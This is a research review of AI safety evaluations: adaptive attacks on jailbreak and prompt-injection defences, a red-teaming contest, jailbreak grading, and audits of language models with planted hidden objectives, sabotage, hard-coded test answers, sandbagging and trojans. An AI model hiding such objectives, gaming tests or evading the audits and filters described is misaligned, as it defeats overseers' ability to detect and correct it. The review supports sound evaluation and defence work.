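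Progress on this leaderboard has been real but slower than the early papers suggested. In the early version that Croce and colleagues describe, the best network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 networks in the same category, and the best reaches 75.28%. Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, which papers rarely state. The best robust network classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points.

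### A planted mistake for the attack to find

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of a useless gradient and warned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences with useless gradients show none of the five signs.

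A stronger check is to give the attack something it should find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by altering the defended network. For each test image, they make two groups of slightly changed copies, one well inside the box and one on its edge. They keep all the network's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. The original image belongs with the inner group, so every copy on the edge is now a counterexample, known in this field as an adversarial example. They then run the defence's original evaluation on the altered network. If the evaluation finds no adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim that the unaltered network has none. SoundnessBench later used planted counterexamples to test verifiers.

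They tried this on the evaluations of thirteen published defences, and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of the images. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two:

- One evaluation found a planted example only 4% of the time. Because of a programming error, parts of the network kept changing during the attack. With the error fixed and a longer search, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.
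- The other defence included a detector, which the original attack had ignored. An attack that took the detector into account reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack tried to change the network's own answer even when that answer was wrong, so the attack sometimes corrected mistakes. The planted test can't reveal this error, because the altered network always starts with the right answer. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Testers can avoid this problem by making the test harder until random guessing does much worse than the attack.

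An evaluation that fails the test may still be right about the defence. Four attacks failed the test although they had broken the real defences. Zimmermann and colleagues compare failing the test to an error in a proof, which removes the reason to believe the theorem but doesn't show that the theorem is false.

Attack programs also differ in quality, even when they are supposed to carry out the same attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) introduced AttackBench in *Evaluating the Evaluators* to rank these programs under identical conditions. They found that many robustness tests use unverified code or give different attacks different amounts of computing time.

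### Twelve language-model defences

The two main threats that researchers defend language models against are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against the user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that most defences have been tested only against fixed lists of known attacks or weak, general-purpose attack programs, and that this is worse than the practice in image classification a decade earlier.

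Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences with attacks they had adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that add instructions around the text a model reads had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard set but let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

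PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, let through 71% of attacks, while three other filters let through more than 90%. A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also block more harmless text, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other kinds of defence.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's own test procedure where they could, so the tasks differ, and chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence. The twelve defences are also only a selection of those published. Comparing the results for a single defence is still informative, because when one test finds 2% and another finds 96%, a company can't use the first to judge whether the defence is safe to rely on.

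### A contest with more than 500 entrants

In a public red-teaming contest, people who had no part in building a defence try to break it. Nasr and colleagues ran one online for some of their prompt-injection defences, and more than 500 people took part voluntarily. The organisers told entrants the contest's purpose and risks, notified the companies whose models they used, and removed personal details from the data.

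On a selected set of scenarios, the human entrants together broke every one, an automated search broke 69%, and the fixed set of known attacks broke none. The comparison somewhat favours the entrants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded. Even so, the automated search missed real weaknesses, as AutoAttack had with k-winners-take-all.

The number of successes is harder to interpret. Entrants produced 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another, but this doesn't show that the second is stronger, since fewer people may have tried to break it. To compare them, a contest would need to report how many attacks people tried and how long they spent. Bounties, which pay outsiders for each successful attack, have the same problem. If nobody claims the money, the defence may be strong, or the prize may have been too small for the work involved.

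Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human attackers how the defence works. They advise academic researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, and to publish them in a form that others can easily attack.

### When a jailbreak only seems to work

Researchers who develop attacks also have reasons to report high success rates, and weak grading can produce them. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but got mostly vague or incoherent answers. Many earlier studies had counted any answer as a success unless the model explicitly refused.

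StrongREJECT is a benchmark with 313 forbidden questions and an automatic grader. Souly and colleagues chose questions that major models refuse and that have checkable answers, because earlier collections contained duplicates, questions that nobody could answer and questions that models answer freely. The grader is a language model that judges whether the answer is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and how specific and convincing it is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. The score is:

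(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A rambling answer that doesn't refuse might get 0 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing, which average to a score of 0.125. A grader that only checks for refusals would give it full marks.

To compare graders, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreaks, and took the median rating for each answer. The second column below shows how far each grader's average score was above or below the human average. The third shows how closely each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

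| Grader | Difference from human score (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Searching for refusal phrases exaggerated success and tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks that overcome a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it agrees to help but answers badly. HarmBench, another automatic grader from about the same time, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, so automatic grading can work if the grader checks what the answer contains.

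Poor grading probably doesn't explain the high attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues found. They used HarmBench for the jailbreak defences and checked by hand that the successful attacks were not exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. They also warn that a grading model can be fooled like any other model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a version of StrongREJECT's grading instructions in which the grader must choose the higher score when unsure how specific or convincing an answer is, which favours the attacker in borderline cases.

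### How much should the attacker know?

Adaptive tests usually assume an attacker who has studied the defence and has plenty of computing power. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a set of rules for attackers as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a real situation where those rules apply. Such an example is hard to find for the standard image test, which lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Someone who wants to fool a real system could often crop the photograph, cover part of it or send a different one. Croce and colleagues accept that a good result on their leaderboard doesn't guarantee safety in use.

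This objection is to the limits on what the attacker may change. The assumption that the attacker knows the defence is easier to justify. Security researchers have made it since the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883, because designs rarely stay secret. Employees change jobs, code leaks, and anyone who can use a product can experiment with it. Athalye and colleagues think a credible test should at least let the attacker send inputs to the network and know its design and training method.

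Nasr and colleagues found that secrecy gave only a little protection to MELON, a defence that relies partly on a hidden instruction. An attack program that knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one with full knowledge of it.

The assumption of ample computing power is more open to dispute. Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, and they don't regard a defence as secure if a day's work on a cluster of processors can defeat it. A company can make such attacks harder by limiting requests, closing suspicious accounts and hiding a filter's confidence scores, which Nasr and colleagues gave to their attack program. They agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A success rate above 90% in their tests means that a skilled and patient attacker will probably get through, but a company can't infer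 from it how many of its actual attackers would.

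## How well do auditing tools find faults planted in language models?

An auditor examining a new language model doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is, whereas people who attack a chatbot's filter know which answer they want from it. To have a known answer to check audits against, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether people or programs can find it without being told what it is.

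### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a blind game from 2025 in which one group of researchers secretly trained a model to have a fault and four other teams tried to find it. The fault concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judges. The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47. The model also exploited errors it had never practised on, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than just a set of habits. It readily admitted this objective at first, so the trainers taught it not to.

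After letting the teams investigate freely, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours. To win, a team had to trace the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the other behaviours. Three of the four teams succeeded. A single researcher on the best team found the revealing training documents within 90 minutes by examining the model's internal activity, although a simple search of the training data would have found them too.

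Access to those documents determined which teams succeeded, since the only team that failed was the one that could not see the training data. A real audit may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams.

Some of the methods did not work on a very similar model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Asking the original model to complete a sentence about the assistant's strange behaviour had revealed something about reward-model errors in 11.4% of attempts, and having it write the user's side of the conversation had done so in 1.2%. Both rates were close to zero on the Llama model.

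### Why researchers use agents as auditors

A team of people can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, so if one team wins with a tool and another loses without it, the reason may be the tool or the people. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts to settle such questions statistically.

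An AI agent can start each run with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat the same game as often as they like, with and without a given tool. Anthropic's agent won the 2025 game 13% of the time and tended to stick with its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate how well the agents would do on other models, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

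Agents can also overlook evidence that they have already collected. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. An agent produced thousands of test conversations, but its summaries and average scores singled out only one saboteur. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report didn't convey this. The test was easy in one respect, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage. But it also included two harmless models, so it could reveal false alarms, which a game with one faulty model can't do.

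### AuditBench and its 56 models

A single model with one planted objective provides only one test case, however many times an agent plays the auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models, each of which plays an invented chatbot called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but treats other users normally. Another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third solves impossible programming problems by storing the answers that the tests expect.

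How testers plant a behaviour may affect how easy it is to find, so Sheshadri and colleagues did it in two ways:

- Transcripts: the model trains on 3,000 conversations in which a chatbot shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Documents: the model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 supposedly showed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models then confessed to the planted behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and transcript-trained models on about 9%. To make the models harder to audit, the researchers had a program extract confessions from another language model, which was told to play PRISM-4 with the behaviour. A second program rewrote the confessions so that they no longer revealed it. The researchers then trained the AuditBench models on the results in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns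 to imitate the rewritten answers. With Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learns to avoid the original confessions, which makes it better at hiding the behaviour. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession give 56 models.

The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers give it at most one other tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it must make ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The researchers then use another language model to check whether any of the guesses is right. On each model, they ran the agent 16 times with each of 12 tools and 16 times with chat alone, which makes 11,648 investigations.

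### The twelve tools

Four of the tools are black-box, which means that they work only with the model's inputs and outputs:

- Prefilling: the agent writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model has to continue from there.
- User sampling: the model writes the user's next message. It learned to keep its secret as an assistant and may not keep it in another role.
- Text completion: the model continues a piece of plain text, with no conversation around it.
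- Petri: a separate auditing program puts the model through 106 standard scenarios, and the agent can read summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations.

Five tools are white-box. They read or change the numbers inside the model, called activations, that it computes on the way to an answer:

- Steering, in two versions: the tool adds a fixed pattern to the activations and shows the agent the altered answer next to the normal one. One version uses a pattern associated with honesty, the other a pattern associated with confessions.
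- Sparse autoencoders: these break the activations down into features that researchers have labelled with topics.
- Logit lens: this shows which words the model would produce if it stopped partway through its calculation.
- Activation oracles: a second language model, trained for the purpose, describes the activations in words.

The last three are scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. The agent can give a hint about what to look for instead of writing every prompt itself. Another language model then writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.

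### What the tools added

These are the agent's success rates across all 56 models, as Sheshadri and colleagues report them:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
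| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The same three techniques ranked highest with scaffolding but did not help the agent without it. The agent therefore gained most from having another model write many varied prompts.

Scaffolded text completion, the best tool overall on AuditBench, works much better on some types of model than on others. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Each of the four types has 14 models, so the tool's overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. The tool asks a model to continue plain text, and the document-trained models probably reveal their behaviour in that format because they learned it from plain text. Half of AuditBench therefore unintentionally favours this tool.

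Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT, the easiest type, and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO, the hardest. On the hardest type, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with KTO. A company that tested them only on the easiest type would have concluded that they help. Nobody knows which type a dangerous future model would resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many types.

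A tool that does poorly on average can still be the right one for a particular fault. With Petri, the agent found a model's habit of giving in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. User sampling with scaffolding exposed the model that flatters Anthropic researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour was planted. When the model had to write a user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

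Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, on a model trained on documents to express scepticism of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had the autoencoder features, which pointed it towards AI governance. But the researchers had adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including this one. All 12 had undergone SFT and count towards the published averages, so some of the tools' advantage on SFT models may come from tuning.

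### When a tool finds evidence and the agent still fails

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, they gave each tool's output to a language model and asked it for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether the output pointed towards it. Several tools produced useful evidence in these tests but did not help the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three causes for it.

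Agents often ignore a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the agent never used it. Scaffolded text completion reliably reveals some behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent found these in only about 15% of runs.

A noisy tool can also distract an agent from questions that would have worked. Under honesty steering, models often confess to faults they don't have, and the agent spends its limited budget investigating them. On the easiest type of model, the agent scored 11 percentage points lower with this tool than with chat alone. Engineers make the opposite mistake with program checkers when they start to ignore warnings after too many false alarms.

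Even good evidence helps only if the agent can interpret it. On a model that stores the expected answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but did not check for stored answers. A judge that already knows the behaviour has a much easier job, just as SV-COMP's validators have an easier job than its verifiers.

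The gap therefore depends partly on the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. A better agent might use the tools more and interpret their output correctly, which could change the tools' ranking. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. Until then, developers can't assume that a tool that produces good evidence in a separate test will lead to a successful audit.

### Faults that nobody meant to plant

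A model may have faults besides the planted one. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 records of investigations, they found that in 20.3% the model had continued past its own answer and invented the user's reply. Almost all of these models had been trained with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the KTO training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The results above come from the retrained models and differ from those in the benchmark's March 2026 announcement.

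Sheshadri and colleagues made all 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, which also has faults of its own. An agent that reports one of these has found a real problem, but it gets no credit unless another of its guesses matches the planted fault. Nearly all the published results come from models built on Llama 3.3 70B, and tools may rank differently on other base models. The researchers also point out that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small, readable part of a model, so these behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

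The scoring is also generous because a run succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right, with no penalty for the wrong ones, whereas SV-COMP deducts points for wrong answers. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could also name the same ten every time, without querying the model, and succeed on 10/14 of the models, or 71%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out before AuditBench and probably didn't know the list, but the list is now public and newer models may have learned it.

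### Contests to find trojans

Organisers of earlier contests had run into faults they had not planted. Those contests were about trojans, also called backdoors, which are planted faults that stay inactive until the input contains a particular trigger. The largest effort was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and the organisers tested them on models they kept private.

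*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main detection strategies. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which was fast but worked much less well on large models. Others searched for the input that triggered the bad behaviour, which took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models. The report also describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models learned from their training data without an attacker planting them, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these in the same way as planted trojans. Reese and colleagues consider trojans in large language models an unsolved problem.

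A 2023 contest showed that planted triggers are hard to recover from a language model. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants saw all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. Text that produced a harmful output was much easier to find than text that resembled a planted trigger. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for resemblance, no better than random sentences written in the style of the known triggers.

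The result of such a contest depends on whether the organisers score a trigger's wording or its effect. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a later contest to find triggers that make a model give forbidden answers. Lower scores meant a more effective trigger. The model scored 2.504 without a trigger and −7.135 with the planted one, while the best team's trigger, which was worded differently, scored −6.972. Under the 2023 scoring, this team would have lost points for not matching the planted text, although its trigger was nearly as effective.

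### Later results on AuditBench

Other researchers have since tried new tools on the AuditBench models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on, called an adapter, that makes each model describe its own behaviour. With the adapter attached to AuditBench models, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The paper's figures for older tools differ from those in the newest version of AuditBench, so the two sets of results can't be combined into one ranking.

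The adapter raises many false alarms. None of the AuditBench models deliberately underperforms on tests, but 15.8% of the adapter's answers about similar models reported such behaviour. It did so about twice as often for models from a 2025 auditing game in which ten earlier methods had failed to reliably identify the deliberate underperformers. On the Llama copy of the model that pleases reward models, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, while the model alone revealed 2. The adapter never identified the objective behind them, which an auditor would most want to know.

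Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look at how easily a model learns a behaviour. They train it on examples of something it rarely does openly, but let only a fraction of the adjustable parameters change. A model that already has a related hidden behaviour should learn this faster than one that doesn't. When 10 to 20% of those parameters could change, seven AuditBench models differed clearly from Qwen3-14B, the model they were built from.

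Kane and colleagues chose these seven models by how clearly they showed their planted behaviour before the extra training, using criteria fixed in advance, so the method may do worse on models whose behaviour is fainter. It also needs an auditor who already suspects something, because the training examples have to relate to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues also made ten models, five with a hidden behaviour and five without. The method told the two groups apart, which ten prompting attacks could not do. But they did not compare it with other tools in a realistic audit.

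Auditors can also compare a model with the one it was trained from. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that isolating the main change in the parameters gives large improvements on document-trained AuditBench models, but results stay close to the baseline on transcript-trained ones. This tool therefore has the same weakness as scaffolded text completion.

Comparing activations has worked well on other planted faults. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which used models with harmful habits such as giving bad medical advice, tools that compare activations scored well above an agent that could only question the model. None of the five white-box tools in the original AuditBench study makes such a comparison. Their poor results are a reason to doubt those five tools, but not white-box auditing in general, especially since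 a company auditing its own model usually still has the earlier version to compare it with.

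## How did other alignment techniques fare when the tests became harder?

On AuditBench, some interpretability tools produced good evidence that the auditing agent then failed to use. Other researchers have found the more basic problem that a method's output can look convincing even when the method has found nothing. They show this with controls that either give the method nothing to find or compare it with a much simpler alternative. Harder tests have also changed conclusions about unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge, and about training against scheming.

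### Heatmaps of an untrained network

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image to show which pixels mattered most to a classifier's output. A program that traces the edges of objects would outline a bird in a photograph without using the classifier, so a saliency map with a similar outline can look like a good explanation of the label "bird" even if it isn't one.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and redrew its saliency maps. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change. For the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, for example, the explanation is the pair of weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. A second test compared the original classifier's maps with those of a classifier trained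 on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had scored well on other measures, but their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the control's result depends on the images used. If a picture contains a single object, maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained the network to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for an untrained one. The 2018 result is still a good reason not to judge a map by eye, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation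 is useless.

### Sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets

When the language model Gemma 2 2B processes a word, each layer produces 2,304 activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of the white-box tools on AuditBench, approximates them as a weighted sum of directions from a much larger dictionary (for example, 73,728 entries). It is trained to make this approximation accurate while using few directions at once, often 100 or 200. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept, so that the active features show which concepts the model is using. Nobody has a list of the model's real concepts to check the features against.

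One way around this is to ask whether SAEs help with a practical task. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text names a basketball player. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that probes built on SAE features slightly outperformed ordinary ones, but they tested only one dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They asked whether a researcher who uses validation data to choose the best of five ordinary probing methods would do better with SAE probes as an additional option.

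Having SAE probes as an extra option made results slightly worse on average when training data was plentiful, and didn't help when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. The probes also did worse than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts.

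Kantamneni and colleagues also worked out how the earlier result could have come about. In their main comparison, SAE probes beat ordinary ones only 2.2% of the time. These probes read only the last word of each text, whereas the Anthropic team had combined information from every word. Doing the same for the SAE probes raised their win rate to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine words too, so more than half of the apparent success had come from a weak competitor. The researchers, who "really wanted SAEs to win", write in their informal account, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that the same thing happened throughout the project.

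Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on requests disguised with some jailbreaks and tested them on requests disguised with others. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the SAE may have failed to learn that concept. An ordinary probe also did worse on the SAE's approximation of the activations than on the originals, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

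SAEs did help the DeepMind team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find similar errors in their own datasets, but then found that logistic regression could reveal them too.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Researchers also use SAE features to steer a model, by strengthening a feature so that the model brings up the concept. Anthropic used this method to make a model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 500 concepts, as well as detection of the same concepts in text. The concepts came from published labels of SAE features, so one might have expected the test to favour SAEs.

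| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The word-count method doesn't use the model's activations at all, yet it detected concepts far better than the labelled SAE features did. Its high score also suggests the detection test was fairly easy, since another language model wrote many of the texts and tended to use telltale words.

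For steering, an AI judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. An SAE therefore scores badly if it makes the model talk about bridges whatever the user asks.

As the last row of the table shows, using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad feature labels explain most of the poor detection score. Choosing the feature this way did not improve steering.

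Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) thought that better labels could also improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, they matched SAE features with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

This comparison favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts. They took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of measuring it on their own concepts, and prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, perhaps because the labels were simpler. But their features came close to prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. SAEs contain some features that control what their labels describe, and a researcher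 with labelled data can find them. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

### Autoencoders with random parts

The tests on which SAEs had looked good include how accurately they approximate the activations, and how well a language model can describe what makes a feature active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave these tests a control much like the random networks used for saliency maps. They trained SAEs in which one part stayed random, in three versions:

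- Frozen decoder: the directions in the dictionary are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can move only a limited distance.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns that activate each feature are random, and training adjusts only the threshold and the directions.

Fully trained SAEs scored only slightly higher than the three random baselines, so a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has learned the model's concepts. The trained SAEs scored 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.87 for the baselines. For detecting a concept from a single feature, they scored 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the baselines.

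The third comparison was on editing facts. Researchers replace some of the features active on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the baselines scored 0.73.

These figures make the baselines sound more random than they were. The soft-frozen version came closest to the trained SAEs, and its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The two stricter versions did clearly worse on some tests:

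| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the approximation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

So training does improve results on two of the tests. The single-feature detection test is harder to defend, because at one setting the frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

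Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite a good approximation score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

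Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of these tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of its measures score an SAE by the effect of deleting the features linked to a concept. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the SAE was trained for longer, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin also compared four close variants of one design. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell them apart, and four of those seven measure only how good the approximation is. The most reliable test of concepts was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

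### Uses that the probing tests leave out

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the DeepMind team's conclusions in an online exchange, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. If a researcher has labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, an ordinary probe can learn the difference directly, and a list of the model's concepts adds little. Another commenter pointed out that the model's notion of harm may differ slightly from the one in the dataset. An SAE that had found the model's notion would then score lower, even though that notion would better predict what the model does next.

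Marks thinks SAEs are most useful when nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions partly from their gender, and every example that researchers have mixes the two. They could look through the SAE's features and delete those about gender, with no labelled data on gender. Marks and colleagues had done this in an earlier study. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed. He still thinks the argument holds for harder cases, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user wants to hear. A commenter doubted that such cases will be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

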